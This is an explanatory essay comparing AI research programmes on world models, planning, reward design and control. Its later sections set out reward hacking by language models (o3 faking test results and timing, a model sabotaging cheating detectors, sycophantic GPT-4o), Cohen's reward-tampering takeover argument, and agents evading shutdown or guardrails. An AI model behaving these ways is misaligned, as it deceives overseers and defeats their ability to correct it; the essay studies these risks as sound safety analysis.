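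A person playing inside Dreamer 4's learned model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to add large structures that the player had never built. Dreamer 4's model still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. With mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with all of them, which supports LeCun's view that most knowledge can come from watching.

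Human recordings weren't essential either. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer found diamonds from scratch by playing the real game while it learned its model. Every agent in that experiment found them within 100 million steps.

Dreamer 4 plans in the sense used by Sutton's own Dyna, which treats learning from imagined experience as planning, although it doesn't look ahead when it plays. MuZero also plans in the ordinary sense of looking ahead while acting, as do the robot arms that LeCun's colleagues controlled with V-JEPA 2-AC. Sutton's claim is therefore wrong as he stated it.

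### Abstractions the agent finds itself

Javed narrowed the claim in the same interview, saying that no system does this "with self-discovered abstractions". Others learn to predict the next second or millisecond, while he and Sutton want more abstract models.

Neither example refutes this version. MuZero learns its own hidden states, but each prediction covers a single action. Dreamer 4 predicts a twentieth of a second at a time, and people chose the tasks it attempted on the way to a diamond, and their order. OptionZero comes closer because it is designed to discover options itself and plan with them, so the claim that "no system" does this is too strong. But the claim still holds for a much more ambitious kind of planning. Nobody has shown an agent that builds layers of abstraction, from muscle movements up to whole journeys, and plans with them in a world as rich as Minecraft.

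Language models present a different challenge to Javed, because they may form and use abstractions without any separate component for the purpose.

### A model that nobody built in

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among its meanings, and says even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a precise form of this last idea in *General agents contain world models* (2025). If an agent can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its world works.

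The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and a researcher wants to learn this only from a robot's decisions. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet either by pressing a red button, after which the door must open on at most 50 of the next 100 pushes, or by pressing a blue button, after which it must open on more than 50. A robot that is good at reaching goals presses blue. The researcher then raises the threshold from 50, and the robot switches to red at about 70. The researcher can therefore infer the door's probability from the robot's choices, even if no part of the robot explicitly stores it.

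The theorem puts a limit on the error of the reconstructed model:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that an action leads to a given result, and n is the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle competently. δ is the agent's shortfall from the best possible agent, so an agent with a δ of 0.2 succeeds at least 80% as often. For the door, at that δ, the error is at most about 0.07 if the robot can handle 101 sub-goals and about 0.007 if it can handle 10,001. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it can pursue very long sequences of sub-goals.

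Rare events and agents that care only about the next step are exceptions. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, the probability estimated from the choices of even a perfect agent with 101 sub-goals could be off by 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about the next step can choose perfectly while its choices give no information about the probabilities.

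The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see and can reach from any other. It also assumes that the world's probabilities never change and that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that the result still holds when the agent sees only part of the world, and when it acts partly at random, provided it succeeds more than half as often as the best possible agent. Cifuentes also showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

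Real agents fail completely at some goals, so they don't meet the theorem's condition of a minimum success rate. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions, and could still recover a model with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to reach longer goals.

This is good news for the language-model companies, because it means a general agent needs a world model but engineers don't have to design one. Richens and colleagues point out that it also weakens the case for avoiding world models. Some researchers hoped to avoid the difficulty of learning one, but the theorem implies that a capable agent will have to learn one anyway.

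But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. A child who reliably catches balls shows through her movements how fast things fall, but can't use this knowledge to work out how long a stone takes to reach the bottom of a well. Similarly, a network might have learned good responses to a huge number of goals but be unable to apply that knowledge to a different kind of goal. The theorem also assumes fixed odds, so it doesn't cover the changing world that Sutton has in mind. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can't learn in advance how the world works will have to do some of its learning as it goes.

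### How language models plan

A reasoning model plans by writing down a possible step and what would follow from it, then writing an alternative if the result looks bad. It does this without a separate search program. The same network proposes the actions and predicts their results, so its world model and its policy share the same weights.

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University tested GPT-4 on puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time, and it solved about a third. When they replaced words like "stack" with unrelated ones but kept the logic the same, it solved almost none. GPT-4 had evidently relied more on familiar wording than on working out what each move would do. In 2024, an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, solved nearly all the ordinary puzzles and about half of the reworded ones.

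By late 2025, GPT-5 solved about as many planning competition problems as LAMA, an established planning program, in tests by Augusto Corrêa and colleagues. Disguising the words in the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, though less than it had for earlier models. But these problems specify exactly what each action does, so they test planning with a known model, which Sutton already accepts machines can do.

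ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, also requires the player to learn the model. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. *VISTA* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with first-time human players. A level earns full credit if the numbers match, less if the player needs more actions, and nothing if it is unsolved, so trying actions at random until something works earns little. Later levels count for more.

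The scores rose quickly in 2026, partly because of how testers ran the models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly in the official set-up, but that its score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these changes, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

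In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it kept its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100%, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. Faisal notes that it did so while keeping its earlier reasoning, and that the best entry in the year's open competition, which ran offline, scored 72.56%.

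The software that raised Astra's score to 99.9% preserves the model's reasoning and doesn't contain the rules of the games or a planner. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues that this software deserves the credit for the score. The gap between the scores with and without it does show how much the model depends on memory, but a person who forgot every thought between moves and had only a notepad would also play worse.

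The costs are further evidence of planning. With notes only, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, and the test cost $48,090. At maximum effort it scored 62.7%, and the test cost only $26,098 because Astra thought more before each move and so needed fewer moves. One would expect this from an agent that replaces trial and error with prediction.

ARC Prize also reported that Astra wrote the mechanics of each unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its actions. Astra learned how a new world works by acting in it and then planned with what it had learned, which is very close to what Sutton said nobody had seen. The shorthand also resembles the private vocabulary of elite athletes, which Javed gave as an example of a self-made abstraction.

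Sutton and Javed could still reply that these are small worlds, and that Astra can describe them in rules because it was trained on human writing. They could also object that Astra learned the rules in its context while its weights stayed fixed. A shorthand it invents in one game isn't stored in the weights, so it can't build further abstractions on that shorthand years later. This is a strong objection to calling Astra a complete agent, but it concerns continual learning. On planning with a learned model, the evidence now favours the language-model companies more than Javed acknowledges.

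### When small errors add up

All learned models make mistakes, and a planner that feeds predictions back into its model can turn small mistakes into large ones. If a model is right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right for 100 steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. To have a 50% chance of correctly predicting the results of all 24,000 actions on the way to a diamond, a model would have to be right about 99.997% of the time.

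The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because many errors, such as a wrong prediction about the colour of a cloud, don't matter for planning. But it is too optimistic in treating errors as independent. After one wrong frame, the model has to continue from a situation that never occurred in its training, so the next error becomes more likely.

Sutton's main remedy is to plan in fewer, longer steps. With option models, an agent might cover the same 100 steps in five predictions. Even if each prediction were right only 95% of the time, all five would be right 77% of the time. This helps only if the agent can learn accurate models of its options, which is harder when an option can end in many places. The agent would also keep correcting its models as it acts.

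LeCun's approach also relies on longer steps at the higher levels of his planned hierarchy. His existing systems mostly limit errors by replanning after a few actions. Fu and colleagues describe how LeWAM, for example, carries out the first five actions of a plan and then observes the world again. A model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time gets five steps in a row right about 95% of the time. But replanning can't repair a bad first move. If a robot must choose between two corridors, and the better choice depends on whether a lift at the far end is working, then before setting off it needs to predict accurately whether the lift works. This may be one reason LeWAM still fails more than half the time on distant goals.

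Dreamer 4 uses several smaller measures to limit the effect of model errors. Its imagined play starts from real recorded moments, and its value function estimates the reward that would follow after the imagined play ends. During prediction, it adds slight noise to the earlier frames so that small flaws in them matter less. Its training also discourages the agent from straying far from how people played, since the model is less reliable for unfamiliar play. MuZero's search stays near familiar moves for much the same reason. Both restrictions make the agent less likely to find a very different strategy.

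Silver's new company can avoid the problem as long as its agents stay in simulated worlds, because the simulator itself determines what happens there. The errors return when an agent moves to the real world. Language-model agents can often check an outcome instead of predicting it. A coding agent, for example, can run a program and read the output. And when a model writes down a game's exact rule, as Astra apparently did, the rule is as accurate at step 100 as at step 1. But few things outside games and software have rules that can be written down exactly.

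### Testing built-in models against emergent ones

MuZero performs better with search than without it, and Dreamer 4 outperforms imitation. Both results are evidence for building in a world model. But they don't settle the question for language models, which have far more data and computing power and seem to have acquired some of the same abilities on their own. Astra's success doesn't show that a separate model would have been useless, either, because nobody has tested an equally well-trained system that has one.

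The theorem suggests a more direct test. Researchers could train an agent without a separate model and then extract the model implicit in its choices, as Richens and colleagues did in their world of 20 states. They would give the extracted model to an ordinary planning program, then test both the program and the original agent on new goals that take many steps. They would also test an agent built around an explicit model from the start, with the same experience and total computing power.

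If the planning program did much better than the agent it came from, the agent would have had the knowledge but used it badly, and adding a separate planner would be worthwhile. If the agent with the built-in model did better than both, Sutton and LeCun would be right to include a model in the design. If the original agent did as well as the other two, even on goals that take much longer to reach than those in its training, a separate model would be unnecessary.

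Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 would suit this test, though extracting a world model from a large network would need methods that don't exist yet. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games whose rules the player must discover, already makes a useful part of the comparison by measuring an agent's progress both with and without the rules. An agent needs a better way to learn its world model if it fails only when it has to discover the rules, and a better way to plan if it also fails when given them.

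## Where an agent's goals come from, and whether they can be controlled

The better an agent plans, the more its goal matters, because it will find ways of reaching the goal that its designers never considered. Every research programme that relies on reward depends on people being able to express what they want as a number. Even if they can, they may lose control of an agent that is very good at increasing that number.

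### Can one number express every goal?

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. A reward can express the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

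1. Of any two options, one ranks higher or they rank equally.
2. The ranking never goes round in a circle.
3. If A ranks above B, it still does when a coin toss may replace either of them with C.
4. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the difference between them, by a factor that depends only on that step, but never reverses it.

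The worth u of a history that starts with step t and continues as h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the first step and γ(t) is the discount, which may vary from step to step. Economists have long used the first four conditions to define rational choice under risk. Those four are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, but calculating such a reward requires remembering the entire past. The fifth condition makes it possible to use an ordinary reward, which depends only on the latest step.

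Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no ordinary reward can express. One is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, with any direction allowed, when the agent knows only its position. Another is to take a different action in each of two situations. For example, suppose a robot passes gates A and B on every round and should open exactly one of them. Opening A earns a, opening B earns b, and leaving a gate closed earns 0. Opening only A must earn more than opening both, so a must be larger than a + b, which means b is negative. But opening only B must earn more than opening neither, so b must also be positive, which is impossible.

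This task breaks the fifth condition, because what the robot should do at gate B depends on what it did at gate A. This is easy to fix if the robot's state records whether gate A is open, because the reward can then depend on that. A more serious problem for general agents is that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues conclude that a designer may need to know exactly where the agent will work.

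Other goals break the third condition. Suppose a delivery firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping average damage to at most 1 unit. The fast route delivers 10 parcels with 2 units of damage, and the slow one delivers 4 with none, so the firm prefers the slow route. If a coin toss decides whether the van goes out at all, the fast route averages 5 parcels and 1 unit of damage, which is within the limit. The slow route averages only 2 parcels, so the firm now prefers the fast one. Bowling and colleagues would say that the firm's goal fails their test of rationality, but regulators often set limits on averages.

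The first condition also excludes some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject values that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Some philosophers think justice and mercy are such values. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* makes Sutton's claim precise, but it doesn't specify which reward a designer should write.

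### The case for several rewards

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver's 2021 paper, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent should receive several rewards and keep them separate. They object especially to weighted sums, which Silver and his co-authors had suggested for combining goals. Suppose a taxi can drive fast, scoring 10 for speed and 0 for safety; cautiously, scoring 0 and 10; or in a balanced way, scoring 4 and 4. If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced style always gets 4 and one of the extremes gets at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced style.

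That is a good argument against weighted sums but a weaker one against using a single number as the reward. If the reward for a trip is the lower of its two scores, the balanced style gets 4 and the others get 0, so a single number can still favour balance. Vamplew and colleagues make a better argument that an agent adapts faster to new priorities if it keeps the two scores apart. When a city decides that safety matters more, such an agent can switch its behaviour almost at once, whereas an agent that has seen only totals has to learn again.

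Separate rewards could also help an agent recognise when to ask for help. For example, a parrot might get loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that tracks the two separately can detect that the trade-off is new and call a person, or shut down if nobody answers. Afterwards, people can see which trade-off it made and adjust it. But someone still has to choose the trade-off, and Vamplew and colleagues admit that a superintelligent system might deceive the people who review its choices.

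### Four ways to supply a goal

| Route | Where the goal comes from | How people can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta Plan | A reward that the agent takes as given | By changing whatever produces the reward |
| Silver and Sutton's 2025 scheme | A network that combines measured signals into a reward | By giving feedback, which retunes the network |
| LeCun's design | Built-in costs and limits, with a goal for each task | By setting a new task, or by redesigning the costs |
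| Language models | Human text, people's preferences, written principles and automatic checks | By giving instructions or retraining the model |

The Alberta Plan is about how to pursue a reward, and leaves open what the reward should be. In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton want users to be able to direct an agent towards any goal. They suggest using a neural network to compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and if the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be exam results.

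User feedback then adjusts the combination. Suppose a fitness assistant compares two plans. Plan A leads to 20,000 steps a day and 5 hours of sleep, and plan B to 10,000 steps and 8 hours. The reward counts steps in tens of thousands and sleep as a share of 8 hours. If all the weight is on steps, plan A scores 2 and plan B scores 1. The user follows plan A and complains of exhaustion, so the network changes the weights to 0.2 for steps and 0.8 for sleep. Plan A now scores 0.9 and plan B scores 1. Silver and Sutton call this two-level optimisation. The agent maximises the measured signals, while a slower process changes the reward to make the user more satisfied.

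LeCun prefers that designers build fixed limits into the planner. These "guardrails" are penalties or constraints that apply to every plan. A kitchen robot's guardrail might forbid fast arm movements when it is holding a knife and someone is nearby. Because the robot checks the guardrails whenever it plans, LeCun argues, users can't bypass them with clever requests, the way they can with language models.

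The guardrail works only as well as the model describes the world. LeCun's models sometimes leave small objects out of their encodings, and if the missing object is a child's hand, the planner can't keep the knife away from it. No one can write a formula for the broader guardrails LeCun has proposed, such as empathy, so the machine would have to learn those from examples, which brings back the problem of a learned reward.

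Language models get their goals from several sources. Companies train them using people's preferences, verifiable rewards, and another model's judgement of whether an answer follows written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These sources can conflict, for example when the principles forbid the quickest way to pass a test.

### Byrnes on the adjustable reward

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like reinforcement learning, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their way of giving AI goals would produce an agent that doesn't care about people and is kind to them only as long as it benefits from being kind.

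Byrnes first argues that an agent can earn reward in unintended ways. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. An agent given five years to raise a Spanish exam score could gather money and computers in case they help, or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's feedback doesn't solve this, because an agent can also force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. The two-level scheme only chooses among possible rewards, so a better way of choosing doesn't help if every one of them would make a very capable agent dangerous.

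His examples are weakest where they treat the reward as a simple function of sensor readings. Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network to compute the reward, and a network that understood the request would not reward the agent for using a paint shaker. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects such failures to return in future RL agents because code, not natural language, defines their rewards. That distinction is less clear for a reward network trained on language. But the agent would still be searching for plans that the network scores too highly, and it would get better at finding them as it became more capable.

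A second problem would remain even if the reward were perfect. An agent usually judges a plan with its learned value function, which the reward corrects only afterwards. In new situations, the value function can disagree with the reward. For example, people often avoid an addictive drug that would be highly rewarding because they don't want to become addicts. A programmer who had written the brain's reward function would see this as a failure of control. If an agent plans to copy itself to another computer, correcting its value function afterwards is too late to prevent the copying.

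Engineers have so far handled such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while. Eventually, though, an agent that plans well will plan ways to avoid being switched off, so impressive results before then are little evidence that more capable agents will be safe.

Silver and Sutton warn that agents with long-term goals give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. They also argue that an agent that keeps learning can cope with broken hardware or a pandemic, and can notice when its behaviour upsets people. Users can correct a bad reward gradually, they say, so an agent told to make paperclips would change course long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

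The paperclip argument depends on whether people can correct the agent in time. Gradual correction works if they see the harm early, can still change the reward, and get honest signals from the agent. A fitness app meets these conditions. Byrnes's objection is about an agent capable enough to prevent them from being met, and the 2025 paper does not answer it.

Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable. Most people care about others for their own sake, so something in the brain's reward system must produce this, and he is trying to find out what it is. He worries much less about today's language models, because they learn their behaviour largely by imitating people. In his view, much of their safety has come from human data, which Silver's company leaves out.

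### An agent that takes over its own reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to seize control of its reward signal. In the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, from Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the idea with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to work out what determines the reward, and its experience is equally consistent with the number on the box and the number the camera sees.

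The agent can test the camera explanation by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent loses one step's reward by running the test, and it gives the camera explanation a probability of only 1%. If that explanation is right, the agent receives 0.4 more reward at every later step. Over 10,000 steps the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40, far more than the 0.6 it loses. If the test succeeds, the state of the world matters to the agent only because someone might remove the paper. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen argues that the agent would use ever more energy to protect its sensors, and could leave people too little to grow food.

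The 2022 paper rests on six assumptions:

1. An advanced agent can think of at least as many explanations for its observations as a person can.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the camera explanation.
4. Testing the explanations is cheap.
5. If no theory rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
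6. An advanced agent will beat weaker opponents, such as people, if winning is possible.

Designers could try to break some of these assumptions. If the agent above cared about only the next 10 steps, the expected gain from the test would be 0.04, and the agent wouldn't run it. But it also couldn't make the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want from their agents. An agent that avoided untested actions would break the second assumption, but would probably discover little.

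The first assumption is the weakest, because the argument also requires the agent to want reward, whatever produces it. An agent may well think of the camera explanation and still not act on it. Byrnes's drug example is a counterexample, since people who refuse the drug understand how rewarding it would be. An agent trained to make the box's number rise might come to care about the box, or about something else that accompanied reward in training.

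Cohen's answer is that agents will face new tasks in which reward is the only evidence of success. An agent that plays an unfamiliar video game fifty times has to learn what produces the score and then pursue it. That seems right for the game, but the agent wouldn't necessarily treat everything else it does the same way, so how far the argument applies depends on the agent's design. Sutton's agent, which never stops learning and plans with a model that predicts reward, comes close to Cohen's description, while a language model with fixed weights is much further from it.

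But Byrnes's version isn't more comforting, because an agent that cares about something other than reward has a reason to stop people from changing its goals. One way it could stop them is by controlling the reward signal.

Some designs remove the incentive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that judge every plan by their current reward function. A plan to rewrite the function so that it always returns 1 then scores badly, because the current function does not reward doing so. LeCun's planner, with its fixed cost function, works in a similar way. But such an agent may resist when its user changes the reward, and Silver and Sutton's scheme depends on such changes. The agent can instead be designed to plan as if its reward will never change, so that it has no reason to prevent a change. These designs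 do not help if the reward function itself rewards the wrong thing.

### Language models that cheat

Reward hacking, an old problem, means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded for points kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race. Language-model agents now do similar things in work that people care about.

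In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had often cheated in its tests. When asked to speed up a program, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had wanted such behaviour, and it answered no every time. The model evidently had the information to recognise that it was cheating, which suggests that a better description of the task would not have been enough to prevent it.

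Researchers at Anthropic found later that year that learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, in 12% of attempts it also tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely prevented the other misbehaviour. This worked because the model could take the instruction into account, so it may not work for an agent that has never learned from human language.

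The closest thing to a test of the user feedback Silver and Sutton propose also took place in 2025. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for an update of GPT-4o. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Users had liked individual answers that together made the assistant worse. The correction Silver and Sutton rely on did work, but it came from people outside the reward loop who noticed the problem and could still switch the model off.

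These cases strongly support the claim that capable agents find the gap between a reward and its purpose. The claim applies to every route, though not equally. Go has no such gap because winning is the whole purpose, which is another reason Silver's early successes are weak evidence about messier goals. His simulated worlds will have gaps wherever the software has a bug, although exploiting a bug there harms nobody. LeCun's planner receives no reward, but it searches for actions that score well in an imperfect model, so it may find plans that exploit the model's mistakes.

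The evidence for Cohen's stronger conclusion is much thinner, because in these cases the models cheated on particular tasks and didn't try to gain lasting control of their reward. In a comment on his 2025 essay, Byrnes called o3's dishonesty a minor flaw that companies would soon fix without new ideas. That was too optimistic, since METR was still finding attempts to cheat in an OpenAI model a year later. If companies struggle to stop cheating they can see, they have little reason to be confident that they could stop a more capable agent that hides it.

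Researchers could test Cohen's argument directly by putting agents in a simulated workplace where tampering with the reward is easy but increases it only in the long run. They could compare agents that learned from scratch with agents that started from human text, at several levels of ability. If tampering grew with ability even in agents that had never gained reward from it, the first assumption would look much stronger.

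### What the leaders say about control

Sutton doubts that people should try to keep control. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he wants people to face AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He favours "decentralized cooperation", in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that they might eventually become our "successors".

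Byrnes replies that agents cooperate only when they gain more from it than from the alternatives. European settlers could have profited from trade with Native Americans, but many profited more by taking their land. He also thinks Sutton wrongly reduces the choice to building superintelligence as fast as possible or banning it forever under a world dictatorship, when people could build it and try to make it care about them. Sutton denies wanting human extinction, and Byrnes doesn't accuse him of it. Part of their disagreement is about values, which no experiment will settle. But Sutton's optimism also depends on a factual question, which is whether machines would cooperate with people who have different goals and can't stop them.

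Silver takes the danger more seriously. He has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system meant to support human well-being would notice people's distress and change course before it covered the world in paperclips, but he didn't claim to have the answers and said that making this safe would take "an enormous amount of research". His company has published little about how it would apply the idea to agents that learn without human data.

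LeCun is the most confident of the three that people will stay in charge. He calls talk of an existential threat "complete B.S." and compares making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, which engineers did by gradual improvement. He argues that machines have no desire to dominate unless someone builds it in. Cohen's argument counts against this, because the agent it describes seeks power only to protect its reward. Byrnes, in a separate critique, argues that LeCun's 2022 design also has an unsolved alignment problem. LeCun's guardrails are explicit, so engineers can inspect and test them, but he has not yet shown them working in an agent capable enough to look for ways round them.

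### Bengio's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, thinks all these programmes are building the wrong kind of machine. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded in 2025, is working on the idea.

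Bengio's proposed system would treat human writing as evidence of what people say, which may differ from what is true. It would not learn to imitate people, because Bengio worries that imitation also passes on human drives such as self-preservation. Byrnes holds nearly the opposite view, that imitation makes today's language models safer. Both could be right, since a model that imitates human text could learn kindness as well as deceit.

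A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents built by others. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if that probability was above a limit. The limit would have to be very low, because at 0.1%, an agent that took 10,000 actions a day, each just within the limit, would cause about ten serious harms a day. The agent would also search for actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, so the predictor, like any learned reward, would have to withstand an agent's attempts to exploit its errors.

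Sutton would object that a system that never acts can't run an experiment to decide between two theories. Bengio wants his system to help scientists design experiments but leave people to decide whether to run them. This keeps a person in control but slows the work, and competing companies may not accept the delay. A short program can also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. Bengio's proposal could therefore show how to build a safer machine, but it would still need rules to stop people from adding such a program.

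## Time horizons, resources and results so far

How soon control becomes an urgent problem depends on when capable agents arrive, and the dates the programmes have given are years apart. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, does not expect to have anything to sell until about 2031. Oak Lab thinks its ideal agent could exist between 2031 and 2036, and Silver's company has given no date.

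| | Alberta Plan and Oak Lab | Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | AMI Labs (LeCun) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Understand intelligence; build a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts | Superintelligence without human data | World models for industry, robots and health care | An automated AI researcher |
| Stated date | 2027–2032 for the plan; 2031–2036 for the 20-watt agent | None | No product for about five years | March 2028 |
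| Date of statement | 2022; 2026 | – | 2026 | October 2025, repeated in September 2026 |
| Money | Undisclosed sum, November 2026 | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | $1.4 trillion planned for computing |
| Team | 5 to 15 people planned at Oak Lab | Seven cofounders; total unclear | Unclear | Thousands of employees |
| Latest result | A learning rule that ignores noise in a data stream | None from the company itself | Research papers by affiliated scientists | "Research intern" target declared met |

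### Alberta after four years

Sutton and colleagues described the Alberta Plan in 2022 as covering the next 5 to 10 years. In a talk that summer, Sutton put the chance that someone could create an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four, according to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022). He expected the chance to rise steeply each year after that as computing got cheaper, and in other talks he has given even odds by 2040. These forecasts cover success by anyone, so a language model that reached human level by 2030 would fit Sutton's dates but refute his view of which method would work.

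The steps of the plan were never meant as a strict sequence, so counting finished ones would be misleading. Step 1 is the closest to having a working solution. Learned step sizes work well for weighted sums, and Oak Lab has extended them to neural networks. But the goal was a method that works on any problem without an expert choosing its settings, and the 1992 algorithm behind this work still needs careful tuning. For Step 2, continual backpropagation keeps a network able to learn, but nobody has shown that it stops the network from forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that he hopes to have far better continual deep learning "in the next couple years".

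Steps 3 and 4 need agents that learn from each moment as it happens. Such agents now exist for single tasks, and researchers outside Sutton's group are also working on the problem, as in *Revisiting Adam for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Luțu and Pascanu, 2026). Steps 5 to 7 concern average reward. Naik, Sutton and colleagues showed in 2024 that subtracting the average from each reward helps standard algorithms on tasks that never end. The complete prototype of Step 8 doesn't seem to have appeared. Parts of Step 10 work in gridworlds and Atari games, but Oak itself is still a design.

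Sutton's own assessment in August 2025 was similar. He graded each of Oak's eight processes on a four-level scale, which galtay reproduces. Only the top grade, "Seems done", means a part is finished. Two of the lower grades are for parts that must wait for other work to be finished, continual deep learning in one case and the rest of the architecture in the other. A delay in Step 2 therefore holds up much of what follows.

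The programme has also had to move between institutions repeatedly. Sutton co-founded DeepMind's Alberta office in 2017 with his two co-authors on the plan. DeepMind closed the office a few months after they published the plan. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reports that he then planned a non-profit, OpenMind Research, to carry out the work. He later joined Keen Technologies and then started Oak Lab.

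If Step 2 takes until 2028, the plan will miss the early end of its range, and researchers would have to finish everything else in four years to meet the late end. That may be possible, because Sutton thinks Step 2 would make the other steps achievable. But researchers would still have to solve feature generation, the main gap in Oak. On the evidence so far, the plan has produced good research on its early steps but is running late.

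### A trillion parameters on 20 watts

Javed told Sequoia Capital that Oak Lab's target of 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, is impossible with current technology because just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than that. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms.

Sutton defended the date with a calculation. If computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, ten years contain 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 is about 100. An agent that will need 20 watts in ten years would therefore need 2,000 watts today. Sutton said the hundredfold gain would take "five to ten years", but at this rate it takes ten, and five years give only a tenfold gain. To reach the target by 2031, Oak Lab would need to be able to run the agent on 200 watts now. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If efficiency doubles every two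 years, ten years give a 32-fold gain, and today's agent could use only 640 watts.

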